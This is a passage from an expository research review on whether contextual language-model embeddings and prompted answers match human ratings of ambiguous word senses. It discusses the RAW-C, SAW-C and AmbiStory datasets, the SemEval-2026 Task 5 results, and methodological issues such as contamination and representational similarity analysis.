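There were also very few annotators, an average of 2.3 per pair in English. Eight people rated "dismiss", which gives 28 possible pairs of annotators. Four of those pairs agreed exactly and one was four points apart, so with only two annotators, D could have been anything from 0 to 4 for the same two sentences. Much of what the systems failed to predict may therefore have been chance. It is also unclear how best to score such predictions. *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (2025), which describes another competition on disagreement, still lists the evaluation of ratings on ordered scales among the questions that need more thought.

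## Ambiguous words in controlled sentences

Two natural sentences that share a word usually differ in topic, length and grammar as well as in the word's meaning. If a model places the two uses far apart, any of these differences could be the cause. Some researchers therefore write their own sentences and change only one word between them, a design called a minimal pair. In both English and Spanish datasets built this way, cosine similarity understates how related people find two uses with the same meaning and overstates how related they find uses with unrelated meanings.

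### One changed word

Trott and Bergen used this design for RAW-C. One set consists of "He saw a fruit bat" and three copies with "furry", "wooden" or "baseball" in place of "fruit". These four sentences make six pairs. "Bat" has the same meaning in two of them (fruit and furry, wooden and baseball) and different meanings in the other four. Only the modifier changes, apart from an occasional switch between "a" and "an". If people rate the fruit and furry bats as closely related and the furry and wooden ones as unrelated, the modifier must account for the difference.

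Trott and Bergen took the words from earlier psychological experiments and looked up both meanings of each word in Merriam-Webster and the *Oxford English Dictionary*. They classed a word as homonymous if its meanings had separate entries and as polysemous if both were under one entry. Neither dictionary separates the meaning of "novel" in "best-selling novel" from its meaning in "thick novel", so Trott and Bergen dropped this word and two others like it. That left 112 words (38 homonymous and 74 polysemous) and 672 sentence pairs.

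Seventy-seven students rated how related the two uses were, from 0 (totally unrelated) to 4 (same meaning). Each student saw one pair per word, so each pair received about 13 ratings. On average, one student's ratings had a correlation of 0.79 with the mean of the others' ratings. A perfect model could score about 0.98 against these averages, according to the Spearman-Brown calculation applied earlier to SCWS.

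Ratings averaged 3.46 for same-sense pairs and 1.31 for different-sense pairs. Within the different-sense pairs, the median was 0 for homonyms and 2 for polysemous words. Ratings for polysemous words varied much more than those for homonyms because some senses are closely connected, as in "a pet chicken" and "a roast chicken", while others have less in common, as in "a desperate act" and "a magic act".

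### What cosine adds to a dictionary

BERT's cosines correlated with the average ratings at 0.58 and ELMo's at 0.53. Together, the two models' cosines explained 37% of the variance in the ratings. The dictionary labels alone, which record only whether the sense is the same and whether the word is homonymous or polysemous, explained 66%. Cosines and labels together explained 71%.

Adding cosines to the labels explains only 5 more points of variance, so the labels also account for 32 of the 37 points that cosine explains alone. Most of cosine's success on RAW-C therefore comes from coarse distinctions already found in a dictionary. The 5 additional points are the evidence that cosine also reflects finer differences, such as those among polysemous words.

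Trott and Bergen then looked at the errors of a linear formula that predicted the ratings from the cosines. Its predictions were too low for same-sense pairs and too high for different-sense homonyms. Trott and Bergen suggest that people have some kind of sense categories, which make uses of a word seem closer within a sense and further apart across senses.

The direction of the errors is weaker evidence for this than it looks, because an imperfect predictor tends to predict values too close to the average. In the invented example below, the best-fitting line is 10 times the cosine, minus 5.

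| Pair | Human rating | Cosine | Predicted rating | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same sense, A | 4 | 0.9 | 4 | 0 |
| Same sense, B | 4 | 0.7 | 2 | −2 |
| Different sense, C | 0 | 0.7 | 2 | +2 |
| Different sense, D | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |

The cosines are higher for the same-sense pairs on average, as they should be, but the predictions are 1 point too low for those pairs and 1 point too high for the others. Adding random noise to a perfect measure of meaning would have a similar effect. The errors show that the labels contain relevant information that cosine lacks, but not whether people store that information as categories.

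The design may contribute to the errors. The vector for "bat" probably partly reflects "fruit" in one sentence and "furry" in the other, which would make the vectors for two uses with the same meaning less similar. The sentences are otherwise identical, which would keep the vectors for different meanings close together. The cosines were also not corrected for rogue dimensions.

### Olive oil and motor oil

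Rivière, Beatty-Martínez and Trott (2024), in *Evaluating Contextualized Representations of (Spanish) Ambiguous Words*, repeated the experiment with 102 Spanish nouns. In one set of sentences, someone buys "aceite de oliva" (olive oil), "aceite de cocina" (cooking oil), "aceite de motor" (motor oil) or "aceite de carro" (car oil). The dataset, SAW-C, has 812 sentence pairs. Its 131 raters came mostly from Mexico, Spain and Chile, and the average correlation between one rater's scores and the mean of the others' was 0.77.

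The main model was BETO, a Spanish version of BERT. Cosine from its best layer correlated with the ratings at 0.61 and explained 36% of the variance. A label marking whether the sense was the same or different explained 61%, and the two together explained 66%. Adding cosine to the label again gained 5 percentage points, although the language, words, raters and model had all changed. All twelve models in the study also erred in the same direction as the models tested on RAW-C.

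BETO separated same-sense from different-sense pairs best in layer 6, but layer 12 predicted the human ratings best. The difference between middle and late layers was small, since layer 7 already explained 35% of the variance. The largest of the twelve models, a Spanish RoBERTa, came closest to the human ratings. The two multilingual models did no better than much smaller Spanish ones.

The models' cosines explained more of the variance when the researchers added full stops to the input sentences, even though the raters had seen the sentences without them. The effect was surprisingly large, especially for the RoBERTa models, and model size was related to performance only when the full stops were included. This may be partly because many of the rogue dimensions described earlier respond to full stops.

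### Newspapers that get wet and fire people

Haber and Poesio focused on regular polysemy, in which many words alternate between the same kinds of meaning. "Chicken" and "lamb" can each mean an animal or its meat, and "newspaper" and "magazine" can each mean an organization, an object or its contents. Haber and Poesio used 28 nouns as the subjects of short, simple sentences, such as "The newspaper fired its editor in chief" and "The newspaper got wet from the rain". Everything after the noun changes, so these sentences control less of the context than minimal pairs do.

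People on Mechanical Turk rated the similarity of each pair of uses with a slider, and the researchers converted the ratings to a scale from 0 to 1. Other people judged sentences that combined both contexts, a test called co-predication. For example, "The match burned my fingers and ended without a winner" sounds absurd because "match" has to refer to two unrelated things at once. A combined sentence that sounds natural suggests that the two meanings are compatible. People don't have to think explicitly about word meanings in this test, but their answers varied more, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.34 against 0.62 for similarity.

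The table gives the average for each kind of pair. The same-sense figures are for polysemous words, and the BERT Large cosines come from the sum of its last four layers.

| Measure | Same sense | Related senses | Unrelated meanings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity rating | 0.89 | 0.73 | 0.17 |
| Acceptability of the combined sentence | 0.83 | 0.64 | 0.41 |
| BERT Large cosine | 0.88 | 0.84 | 0.64 |
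| ELMo cosine | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.82 |

BERT Large's cosines cover a much narrower range than people's similarity ratings, but same sense, related senses and unrelated meanings are spaced similarly in both. People's ratings fall by 0.72 from same sense to unrelated meanings, and 22% of that drop occurs between same sense and related senses. For BERT Large's cosines, the share is 17%.

BERT Large correlated with the similarity ratings at 0.69, BERT Base at 0.64 and ELMo at 0.52. Averaging the word2vec vectors of all the words in each sentence gave only 0.21, so BERT's scores can't come just from the similarity of the surrounding words. People's judgments of the combined sentences correlated with the similarity ratings at 0.70, so BERT Large predicted the ratings about as well as those judgments did.

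### Why an earlier study found 0.21

A smaller 2020 study of ten words by the same researchers found a correlation of only 0.21 between BERT Base and human ratings. Switching to BERT Large explains little of the gap, because BERT Base reached 0.64 on the new data. Using the last four layers instead of the last one added only about 0.06.

Haber and Poesio suggest that changes to the data explain the difference. They had dropped proper nouns, whose vectors were unstable, collected new ratings for two noisy words, and enlarged the dataset. They had also added homonyms, which produced a group of pairs with very low ratings.

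The effect of the homonyms could be large even if BERT is no better at distinguishing related senses. Suppose the correlation is w within the homonyms and also within all the other pairs. Let p be the share of homonyms, and let a and b be the gaps between the two groups' average ratings and average cosines, measured in standard deviations within a group. The overall correlation is then

r = (w + p(1 − p)ab) / √((1 + p(1 − p)a²)(1 + p(1 − p)b²))

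With the invented values w = 0.2, p = 0.15, a = 4 and b = 3, the overall correlation is 0.68, so a modest share of easy cases can turn a poor correlation into a good one.

However, homonyms probably aren't the whole explanation. Haber and Poesio also compared the similarities between the senses of each polysemous word. BERT Large's similarities correlated with people's similarity ratings at 0.49 on average, and the two human measures correlated with each other at 0.54. Most words have too few senses to give a reliable result individually, but the average suggests that BERT Large reflects some differences between related senses.

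It does so better for some kinds of polysemy than for others. When the researchers grouped BERT Large's vectors automatically, the groups usually matched the senses of words that can mean an animal or its meat, or a meal as food or as an event. The groups were consistently wrong for "beer", "wine", "milk" and "juice", which can mean a drink or a container of it. People's ratings showed no clear pattern for these words either.

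### Does BERT separate homonymy from polysemy?

Trott and Bergen found that BERT and ELMo placed homonymous meanings further apart than polysemous ones, as expected, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.14). Nair, Srinivasan and Meylan (2020), in *Contextualized Word Embeddings Encode Aspects of Human-Like Word Sense Knowledge*, had found a clear difference for BERT.

The study used 32 words with three to seven WordNet senses each. Students read a definition and an example of each sense, then arranged the senses on a screen, placing related ones close together. For the model, the researchers took natural sentences labelled with WordNet senses, averaged BERT's vectors for each sense, and compared the averages. The similarities between these averages correlated with the students' arrangements at 0.565. In a follow-up analysis, homonymous senses were further apart than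 polysemous ones, both on the screen and in BERT's vectors.

Trott and Bergen suggest that natural sentences explain the conflict. A passage about a data table and one about a dining table differ in many words, and BERT can use all of them, whereas in RAW-C it has only a single modifier to tell the senses apart. Averaging probably helps explain the conflict too, since a cosine between averages can reveal a small, consistent difference that is obscured when RAW-C compares single uses.

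Haber and Poesio's results complicate this explanation, because BERT clearly separated homonyms from polysemous words even though the sentences were short and invented and each cosine compared two single uses. But their polysemous words have closely related meanings, while RAW-C includes many metaphors, such as brain cells and prison cells. Converted to a scale from 0 to 1, RAW-C's average rating for different-sense pairs is about 0.44 for polysemous words and 0.11 for homonyms, a gap of 0.33. The gap in Haber and Poesio's data is 0.56, so BERT had a larger difference to reproduce. Haber and Poesio also point out that some RAW-C sentences use compounds, such as "ice cone" and "traffic cone", which specify the meaning directly rather than through context.

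The statistical tests differ as well. Trott and Bergen analysed BERT and ELMo together, so a weak result for ELMo could have hidden a stronger one for BERT. Nair and colleagues did their own labelling of homonyms and polysemous words, and their result comes from an exploratory analysis of a small set. The findings are compatible if BERT separates homonymy from polysemy, but less reliably when the context gives a single clue or when a polysemous word's meanings are far apart.

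Nair and colleagues also found a measure that did better than cosine. They trained a classifier to identify a word's sense from its BERT vector and counted how often it confused one sense with another. On the 20 words with enough data, these confusions correlated with the human arrangements at 0.65, compared with 0.52 for cosine. The comparison isn't entirely fair because the classifier learned from sense labels, but it suggests that BERT's vectors contain information about relatedness that cosine doesn't capture well.

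### Larger left-to-right models

SAW-C is unsuitable for left-to-right models because Spanish modifiers follow the noun, the same problem that led Haber and Poesio to exclude GPT-2. Scott, Pat and Liesaputra (2026) tested such models, including Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen2.5-32B, in *Divergent large language model predictions from convergent representations in ambiguous word pairs*. As mentioned earlier, they found that a word's two senses were furthest apart in the middle layers and closer again near the end. In the Qwen model, the median cosine distance was 0.38 in the early layers, 0.63 in the middle and 0.42 in the late ones. Homonyms and words that have gained a related meaning, such as "mouse", showed much the same pattern. The study used no human ratings, so it doesn't show whether these distances match people's judgments.

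It also shows what can go wrong without tightly controlled sentences. Some of its pairs put the informative word before the ambiguous one, as in "dark cloud" and "data cloud". Another pair, "The bank of the river was muddy" and "I need to go to the bank to deposit money", puts it after. In a left-to-right model, "river" and "money" can't affect the vector for "bank", so the distance between the two vectors must reflect differences in the preceding words.

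To check that the distances reflect meaning, Scott and colleagues compared them with distances for words that change position but keep their meaning, such as "cat" in "The cat chased the mouse" and "The mouse chased the cat". In Llama, the median distances in the early, middle and late layers were 0.11, 0.22 and 0.19 for these words, compared with 0.48, 0.55 and 0.48 for homonyms. But the reordered sentences contain the same words, whereas the homonym sentences usually don't, so vocabulary could explain part of the gap. The distances for the reordered words also rise and then fall, which suggests that this pattern is not specific to ambiguous words. Pairs like "fruit bat" and "furry bat" would be a better control because the surrounding words change while the sense stays the same.

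In another experiment, the researchers copied a vector from one sentence of a pair into the model's processing of the other. When they did this in late layers, about 95% of the model's ten most likely next words matched those of the source sentence. They conclude that late vectors still carry the distinction between senses, even though cosine shows it less clearly. However, in one of their example pairs, "I went to the bank for money" and "I went to the bank for fishing", the sentences are identical up to "bank", so swapping that word's vectors would change nothing. The strong effects must therefore come from other pairs or from a later position in the sentence.

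### Are senses categories or a continuum?

According to *Are lexical representations graded or discrete?*, psychologists who study how people retrieve words usually assume that the mind stores words as separate entries. On this view, "bat" has one entry for the animal and another for the baseball bat, while "paper" has a single entry that covers both printer paper and term paper. Others argue that the mind has no such entries. In the psychologist Jeffrey Elman's account, a word is a cue that moves the mind through a continuous space of meanings, and a "sense" is just a name for a region where many uses of the word end up.

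Trott and Bergen (2023), in *Word Meaning Is Both Categorical and Continuous*, propose a hybrid account. They compare senses to colour categories, which can make two shades seem more different when they have different names. Similarly, a boundary between senses could increase the distance between uses on either side of it and reduce distances within each sense. The errors on RAW-C fit this idea, but the top point of the rating scale was labelled "same meaning", which may have encouraged people to think in categories.

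They therefore ran an experiment that never mentioned word meanings. People read a sentence, such as "They liked the marinated lamb", and pressed a key to show whether it made sense. They then did the same for a second sentence with the same ambiguous word, for example one about a friendly lamb. Nonsense sentences in between kept the task from being trivial. The accounts differ on what should slow people down on the second sentence.

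| Account | Effect of distance in context, beyond the sense boundary | Effect of the sense boundary, beyond distance |
|---|---|---|
| Separate entries | No | Yes |
| Continuous space | Yes | No |
| Hybrid | Yes | Yes |

Trott and Bergen measured distance with the cosine between BERT's vectors and took the sense boundaries from dictionaries. Their first experiment had 180 participants. When the sense stayed the same, 89% of responses were correct, and the correct ones took an average of 1.07 seconds. When the sense changed, 80% were correct, and those took an average of 1.16 seconds. The sense boundary affected both speed and accuracy after controlling for BERT's distance, while distance affected speed but not accuracy after controlling for the boundary. A second experiment with 187 people gave the same results.

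Greater distance slowed people down even within a single sense, which is hard to explain if all uses of a sense share one stored meaning. Homonymy had no detectable effect beyond those of distance and the sense boundary, although it did have one in the RAW-C ratings. The results therefore fit the hybrid account best.

They assume, however, that BERT's cosine measures distance in people's minds well. If it is only a rough measure, controlling for it leaves some continuous variation unexplained, and the sense labels can account for some of that variation. Trott and Bergen recognize this objection and consider whether transforming BERT's distances could remove the need for labels. A transformation that keeps the distances in the same order can't raise Spearman's correlation with the RAW-C ratings above 0.58. If human meanings are purely continuous, people must therefore order the pairs differently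 from BERT. That could happen without sense categories, for instance if people give more weight to features that have little effect on BERT's cosines.

Physical experience is an obvious candidate for such features. In *Contextualized Sensorimotor Norms*, Trott and Bergen (2022) had 283 students read RAW-C's 448 sentences. The students rated how strongly they experienced what the ambiguous word named, either through each of six senses, including sensations inside the body, or through each of five parts of the body. Fish markets and flea markets received much higher ratings than housing markets and stock markets, especially for vision. Averaging the ratings gives each use of a word a list of 11 numbers, and the cosine distance between two lists measures how differently people experience the two uses.

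This distance improved predictions of relatedness even when the formula already included BERT's distance and the dictionary labels, so BERT's cosines don't capture everything relevant about physical experience. But even with this richer continuous measure added, whether the two uses had the same sense was still by far the best single predictor, which favours the hybrid account. The evidence isn't conclusive, because the 11 ratings leave out much of what people know about a word, such as the social situations in which they use it.

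The same study compared its new ratings with an older set of sensorimotor norms for about 40,000 English words rated in isolation. For the ambiguous words in RAW-C, the older ratings were closer to the new ratings for a word's more dominant sense. People therefore seem to lean towards a word's most familiar meaning when they rate it on its own.

The vectors may still contain some of the information that cosine misses. Feng and colleagues trained small neural networks to predict the contextualized sensorimotor ratings from a word's vector, and Llama's vectors worked about as well as BERT's. Unlike cosine, a network can learn to rely on the few dimensions that matter for a particular rating.

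## Reading vectors or asking the model

When researchers report that a language model agrees with people about word meaning, they may have compared its vectors, looked at the probabilities it gives to words, or asked it a question and scored the written answer. The same model can do well on one of these measures and badly on another, because each measure involves different steps between what the model has learned and its score.

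RAW-C contains the sentences "He saw a fruit bat" and "He saw a wooden bat". A researcher can compare the two uses of "bat" by computing the cosine between their vectors, but the result depends on how the vectors are read from the model.

Probabilities come from the model's output. The model turns its final vector into a score z for every word piece in its vocabulary, then converts the scores into probabilities:

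P(w | context) = exp(z_w) / Σ exp(z_x)

The sum covers the whole vocabulary. A model that handles "bat" correctly should assign "It flew away" a higher probability after the first sentence than after the second. Rogue dimensions don't distort this comparison, since it involves no cosine. But probabilities also depend on grammar, style and how common the words are, so the researcher has to compare texts that differ mainly in meaning.

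The third option is to ask the model how related the two uses are, on a scale from 0 to 4. To answer well, it has to follow the instructions and use the scale as people do. It may write out some reasoning first, which can change the answer, and the test may have been in its training data.

### When a prompt fails

Hu and Levy (2023), in *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models*, compared asking models written questions with measuring their word probabilities directly. To test grammar directly, a researcher can give a model "The keys to the cabinet" and check whether "are" is more probable than "is". The researcher can also quote the phrase and ask the model which word is most likely to come next. A model that answered perfectly would give the same probabilities both ways, but this isn't guaranteed.

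Hu and Levy tested six models (three versions of Flan-T5 and three of GPT-3 and GPT-3.5) with three kinds of prompt. One task used 395 pairs of sentences such as "The archer released the arrow" and "The archer released the interview". Direct measurement of the models' probabilities generally did as well as prompting or better. Prompted results matched the direct ones less closely as tasks became less like predicting the next word.

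Hu and Levy conclude that a failed prompt cannot prove that a model lacks the knowledge being tested. All six models they tested date from 2022 or earlier, and current ones follow instructions much better, so the gap between prompted answers and measured probabilities may now be smaller. Their conclusion would still hold, because any wrong answer could come from how the question was asked rather than from missing knowledge. Researchers often can't check which it was, since many companies don't release their models' probabilities. OpenAI removed access to most of the probabilities for one of its GPT-3.5 models two days before the paper was accepted.

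### Circles and ellipses

Cosine similarity is the same whichever word comes first, but order often matters when people compare things. "Ellipses are like circles" sounds more natural than "circles are like ellipses". *Circles are like Ellipses, or Ellipses are like Circles* (Zhang, Campbell and colleagues, 2021) used BERT's probabilities to test for this asymmetry.

Their human data came from three free-association datasets, including the Florida one behind SimLex-999. P(b | a) is the share of people's responses to the cue word a that are b. The log asymmetry ratio compares the two directions:

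LAR(a, b) = log P(b | a) − log P(a | b)

Suppose 30 of 100 people answer "circle" when shown "ellipse", but only 2 of 100 answer "ellipse" when shown "circle". The natural logarithm of the ratio is ln(0.30/0.02), or about 2.7. A value of 0 would mean no asymmetry.

For BERT, the researchers collected Wikipedia paragraphs that contained both words, hid b, and recorded the probability BERT gave it. They then calculated

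P(b | a) = (1/N(a)) Σ P_BERT(b | c)

where the sum covers the paragraphs c that contain both words, and N(a) is the number of paragraphs that contain a. They hid a instead to get P(a | b). For static embeddings, they derived the probabilities from the lengths and directions of the vectors.

The first three columns below give Spearman correlations between human and model asymmetry on these datasets.

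| Model | Small World of Words | Florida | Edinburgh | MEN | SimLex-999 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| word2vec | 0.05 | 0.17 | 0.05 | 0.74 | 0.33 |
| GloVe | 0.41 | 0.39 | 0.34 | 0.74 | 0.37 |
| fastText | 0.15 | 0.26 | 0.16 | 0.79 | 0.45 |
| BERT, 12 layers | 0.42 | 0.38 | 0.45 | 0.26 | 0.36 |
| BERT, 24 layers | 0.49 | 0.46 | 0.52 | 0.07 | 0.16 |

The larger BERT did best on asymmetry in all three datasets, although the smaller one scored about the same as GloVe on two. On the ordinary similarity benchmarks, both versions mostly did worse than the static embeddings. Zhang and colleagues take this to mean that BERT does not encode word meaning as well as static embeddings do, but is very good at matching words to contexts.

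The similarity scores don't support the first half of that conclusion, because they are the geometric mean of the two probabilities, √(P(a | b) P(b | a)), and don't come from BERT's vectors. When Bommasani and colleagues averaged vectors from a 12-layer BERT over many sentences, they got about 0.51 on SimLex-999, compared with 0.36 here. Word2vec's scores also depend on how they are computed. Its asymmetry score on Small World of Words rises from 0.05 to 0.27 when the researchers add its second set of vectors, which represent neighbouring words.

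BERT's success on asymmetry also needs a control for word frequency. Substituting the formula for P(b | a) into the log asymmetry ratio gives

LAR(a, b) = log(N(b)/N(a)) + log(Σ P_BERT(b | c) / Σ P_BERT(a | c))

The first term depends only on how many paragraphs contain each word. Suppose "ellipse" appears in 1,000 paragraphs and "circle" in 20,000, and BERT predicts the two words equally well where they occur together. The ratio is then log 20, or about 3.0, and comes entirely from the paragraph counts. People may also tend to answer with common words, so a score based on the counts alone could correlate with their answers. Running that baseline would show how much BERT contributes.

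Because the score is averaged over paragraphs, it can't show how BERT processes a word in a particular sentence, even if BERT contributes most of the score. An averaged vector has the same limitation.

### Short stories with an ambiguous word

Tests of written answers can use much longer contexts. *AmbiStory* (Gehring and Roth, 2025) presents a dataset of short stories whose fourth sentence contains an ambiguous word. In one, a couple's supply of home-grown fruit runs low, and they "went out for a date". Depending on the ending, they go to a supermarket because there were none to pick, or to a Hawaiian restaurant with a long dessert menu.

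The words came from a collection of puns, because both senses of a pun fit the same sentence. Paid online workers wrote the ambiguous sentences, and GPT-4o wrote three opening sentences for each. Other workers wrote two endings, each meant to favour one sense. Each story has three versions, one with each ending and one with no ending. Each version has two senses to rate, so every story produces six items. The dataset has 3,798 items and 19,049 ratings.

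At least five people rated each item from 1 (the sense is impossible) to 5 (it is the only plausible one). They saw only one sense and had to think of any others themselves. Switching from one ending to the other changed a sense's mean rating by 1.18 points on average. Raters also favored familiar senses. When a story with no ending called hotel blankets "pretty lousy", everyone gave "very bad" a 5, but "infested with lice" got only 2s and 3s.

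AmbiStory became SemEval-2026 Task 5, a competition held in January 2026. The organizers scored predictions by their Spearman's correlation with the average human ratings and by accuracy, which counted a prediction as correct if it was within one standard deviation of the average, or within 1 point if the standard deviation was less than 1. The final ranking used the mean of the two scores, as Gehring (2026) announced in *Evaluation Phase Starting Now*.

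The accuracy measure is so lenient that answering 4 every time gets 56% of the test items right. The measure can also count an answer as correct when nobody gave it. *COGNAC at SemEval-2026 Task 5* (Islam and Erana, 2026) gives the example of an item rated 1, 1, 4, 4 and 5. The average is 3, so an answer of 3 is correct, while an answer of 1 is wrong even though two of the five people chose it. In about a sixth of the items, at least one person chose 1 and another chose 5.

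### Embeddings, trained models and prompts

Wu, Markchom and Liang (2026), in *NCL-UoR at SemEval-2026 Task 5*, compared three kinds of system on these stories. The first turned the story and the definition of the sense into one vector each, then predicted the rating from the cosine, other distances between the vectors, and simple features such as text length. The second used ELECTRA and DeBERTa, two relatives of BERT, further trained on the human ratings. The third used language models that answered a written prompt.

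| Type | System | Correlation | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embeddings | MPNet | 0.109 | 51.3% |
| Embeddings | RoBERTa | 0.133 | 52.2% |
| Trained on ratings | ELECTRA-large | 0.527 | 63.9% |
| Trained on ratings | DeBERTa-large | 0.492 | 67.6% |
| Prompted, with rules | Llama 3.2, 3B | 0.134 | 52.2% |
| Prompted, with rules | Ministral 3, 8B | 0.472 | 59.4% |
| Prompted, with examples | GPT-5.2 | 0.635 | 71.3% |
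| Prompted, with rules | GPT-5.2 | 0.717 | 76.0% |
| Prompted, with rules | GPT-4o | 0.731 | 79.4% |

Both embedding systems were less accurate than answering 4 every time. Wu and colleagues conclude that similarity between embeddings can't capture how a story supports or contradicts a meaning. That conclusion is fair for their systems, but those systems never used the ambiguous word's own vector. They used a single vector for a whole story, such as one of about 50 words in which a man saves up for an anniversary, and little of that vector may concern the word "ring". A test of contextualized embeddings would compare the vector for "ring" in the story with vectors for "ring" in clear examples of each sense.

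The gap between trained and prompted systems is also smaller than it appears in the table. In *ConTexT at SemEval-2026 Task 5*, Faisal, Shah and colleagues (2026) trained a larger DeBERTa, first on Word-in-Context and then on the spread of human ratings for each item. The model reached a correlation of 0.70 and an accuracy of 78%, close to GPT-4o's results in the table.

A team called SRCB won the competition with a correlation of 0.86 and an accuracy of 93%, according to Islam and Erana, whose own system came fourth with 0.83 and 88%. Both of SRCB's figures exceed the "human upper bound" of 0.834 and 89.2% in the AmbiStory paper, but that bound is the average score of the best annotator in each group, not a real limit. If the reported agreement of 0.506 is the correlation between two raters, the Spearman-Brown formula puts the ceiling for averages of five ratings at about 0.91, not far above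 SRCB's 0.86.

### How much the prompt decides

The rule-based prompt told models to rate a sense 1 or 2 if the ending clearly contradicted it, and 5 only if the ending explicitly confirmed it. For GPT-5.2, replacing examples with these rules raised the correlation from 0.635 to 0.717, though its vectors for the story could have been equally good with both prompts. The rules also partly conflict with human judgment. They never allow a 5 when the story has no ending, but the average human rating rounds to 5 for 13.6% of such items in the test set.

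Some of Wu and colleagues' results suggest that model size matters more than prompt design. With the same rules, correlations ranged from 0.134 for the 3-billion-parameter Llama to 0.731 for GPT-4o, a much larger difference than the one between prompts. Wu and colleagues say that prompt design matters more, because GPT-4o slightly outperformed the newer GPT-5.2.

Islam and Erana tried three prompts with ten models on the development data. The first asked only for a rating, the second asked the model to reason through five steps before rating, and the third showed both senses together and asked for a rating of each. The average of correlation and accuracy was 0.72 for the first prompt, 0.69 for the second and 0.74 for the third. For GPT-5 nano, the averages were 0.74, 0.67 and 0.80. Reasoning lowered the scores of six of the ten models, perhaps because it led them to analyses that ordinary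 readers wouldn't make.

More examples don't always help. *SwanNLP at SemEval-2026 Task 5* (Sumanathilaka, Micallef and colleagues, 2026) added similar stories with human ratings to the prompt. Going from one example to three in each of three categories cut the correlation for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite from 0.706 to 0.531, while GPT-4o's rose slightly, from 0.746 to 0.755.

Averaging the answers of several models was more reliable. When the answers of Islam and Erana's three weakest models were averaged over all three prompts, they scored 0.812, about the same as the best single model. The target is also an average of several people's ratings, so averaging probably helps partly by cancelling out the quirks of each model and prompt.

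The way a model uses the rating scale can also hide what it knows. When Gehring and Roth asked an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 for ratings, 99% of its answers were 2 or 4. After further training on AmbiStory, it used the whole scale, and its correlation without examples in the prompt rose from 0.462 to 0.725. None of the ambiguous words in the test set appeared in that training, so the model can't have learned their meanings from it. More likely, it learned to weigh the evidence in these stories and express the result as a rating.

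### Memorized tests

A language model trained on web pages may have seen a benchmark along with its answers, a problem known as contamination. The SimLex-999 ratings are online, so a model asked to rate "old" and "new" could in principle repeat the published 1.58. Vector comparisons are less vulnerable to contamination, because a model can memorize the ratings without its word vectors changing to match them.

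Using new material is the simplest safeguard against models having seen the test items in training. Hu and Levy used 384 sentences that had been public since 2018, so they added 222 items from news articles published in one week of March 2023, after their models' training data ended. The AmbiStory organizers withheld the test answers until the competition ended. The answers are now public, so a high score from a model trained since then is weaker evidence.

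A model can be familiar with a benchmark's text even when the answers are withheld. GPT-4o wrote the openings of the AmbiStory stories and corrected the spelling in other sentences. That may have made the stories easier for it than for other models, and might help explain its small lead over GPT-5.2.

Familiarity with WordNet can also lower a model's agreement with people. In one story, a backpacker "ended up in a strange state" that she liked and would visit again. People gave an average rating of 4.4 to the definition of "state" as an administrative district of a nation, but three of the four models shown that had no extra training rated it 2. Gehring and Roth suggest that such models may have learned WordNet's distinction between a state that is part of a country and one that is a country, which most readers ignore.

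### Matching ratings, different patterns

A model can match people's average ratings while differing from them on which items are alike. Representational similarity analysis tests for this. The researcher takes n items, computes the distance between every pair in each of the two systems, and correlates the two lists of n(n − 1)/2 distances. Because the method compares only distances, the systems can be of different kinds, such as a set of ratings and a set of vectors. Nair and colleagues used the same idea to compare students' arrangements of word senses with BERT's vectors.

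In the invented example below, people and a model rate three sentences on three questions.

| Sentence | People's ratings | Model's ratings |
|---|---|---|
| A | 9, 5, 1 | 8, 5, 2 |
| B | 7, 5, 3 | 7, 5, 3 |
| C | 8, 5, 2 | 9, 5, 1 |
| Average | 8, 5, 2 | 8, 5, 2 |

The averages are identical, but people's distances for the pairs AB, AC and BC are 2.83, 1.41 and 1.41, while the model's are 1.41, 1.41 and 2.83. The correlation between the two lists is −0.5 because the model swapped the ratings for A and C.

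Bollepally, Yamauchi and colleagues (2026), in *Representational Similarity Alignment of Figurative Language in Humans and Large Language Models*, applied this analysis to 240 sentences, including idioms ("bite the bullet"), sarcasm, jokes, recent slang ("This food is gas"), and plain and emotional sentences. Half of the 240 were altered versions, such as "eat the bullet". Several language models and 211 students rated each sentence from 1 to 10 on 40 questions, such as whether it was sarcastic or concerning. Each student rated about 32 of the sentences.

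The researchers first averaged the ratings for each type of sentence and correlated the models' averages with people's across the 40 questions. They then treated the 40 ratings of each sentence as a vector and compared the distances between sentences. They used two prompts, the second with stricter instructions about the format of the answer.

| Model | Ratings, first prompt | Distances, first prompt | Ratings, second prompt | Distances, second prompt |
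|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.74 | 0.63 | 0.76 | 0.64 |
| Gemma 2, 9B | 0.68 | 0.61 | 0.71 | 0.65 |
| Mistral, 7B | 0.68 | 0.49 | 0.69 | 0.49 |
| Llama 3.2, 3B | 0.31 | 0.49 | 0.30 | 0.19 |

Except for Llama with the first prompt, the models matched people's ratings better than their pattern of distances. Idioms and slang showed some of the clearest differences. Larger versions of Gemma, with up to 31 billion parameters, did not improve consistently.

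Bollepally and colleagues conclude that similar answers can come from different underlying representations. Their experiment can't show this, because both measures come from written ratings and neither uses the models' internal vectors. The first measure also averages over many sentences, which removes much of the noise, while the second compares single sentences. Noise may therefore explain part of the gap between them. Comparing two groups of people would show how much, but the paper gives the correlation between the groups' distances as 0.95 to 1.00 in one place and 0.75 to 0.85 in another.

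*From Associations to Activations* compares a model's internal vectors with the same model's answers. Eight open models completed two tasks with 5,000 nouns. In one, they chose from a list of 16 words the two most related to a cue. In the other, they produced five words associated with the cue. Across 17.5 million trials, the researchers counted how often each cue led to each response, and treated two cues as similar if they led to similar responses.

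Similarities based on the choices matched the vector similarities much better than similarities based on free association did. The researchers think this is because the lists made each model compare the cue with every other noun, whereas in free association two cues often share few responses. The task therefore affects how much information a model's answers contain about its vectors. The choices also helped predict similarities for words left out of the analysis, beyond what fastText, BERT or the other models' vectors could predict. This suggests that written answers contain some information about a model's own vectors, at least for single nouns.

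### Right answers from identical vectors

The three versions of each story in AmbiStory are identical up to the end of the fourth sentence, so a left-to-right model gives the ambiguous word the same vector in all three. No cosine based on that vector can predict how the ending changes people's ratings. The model can still rate the senses correctly, because it processes the ending before it answers and can combine the information in later positions.

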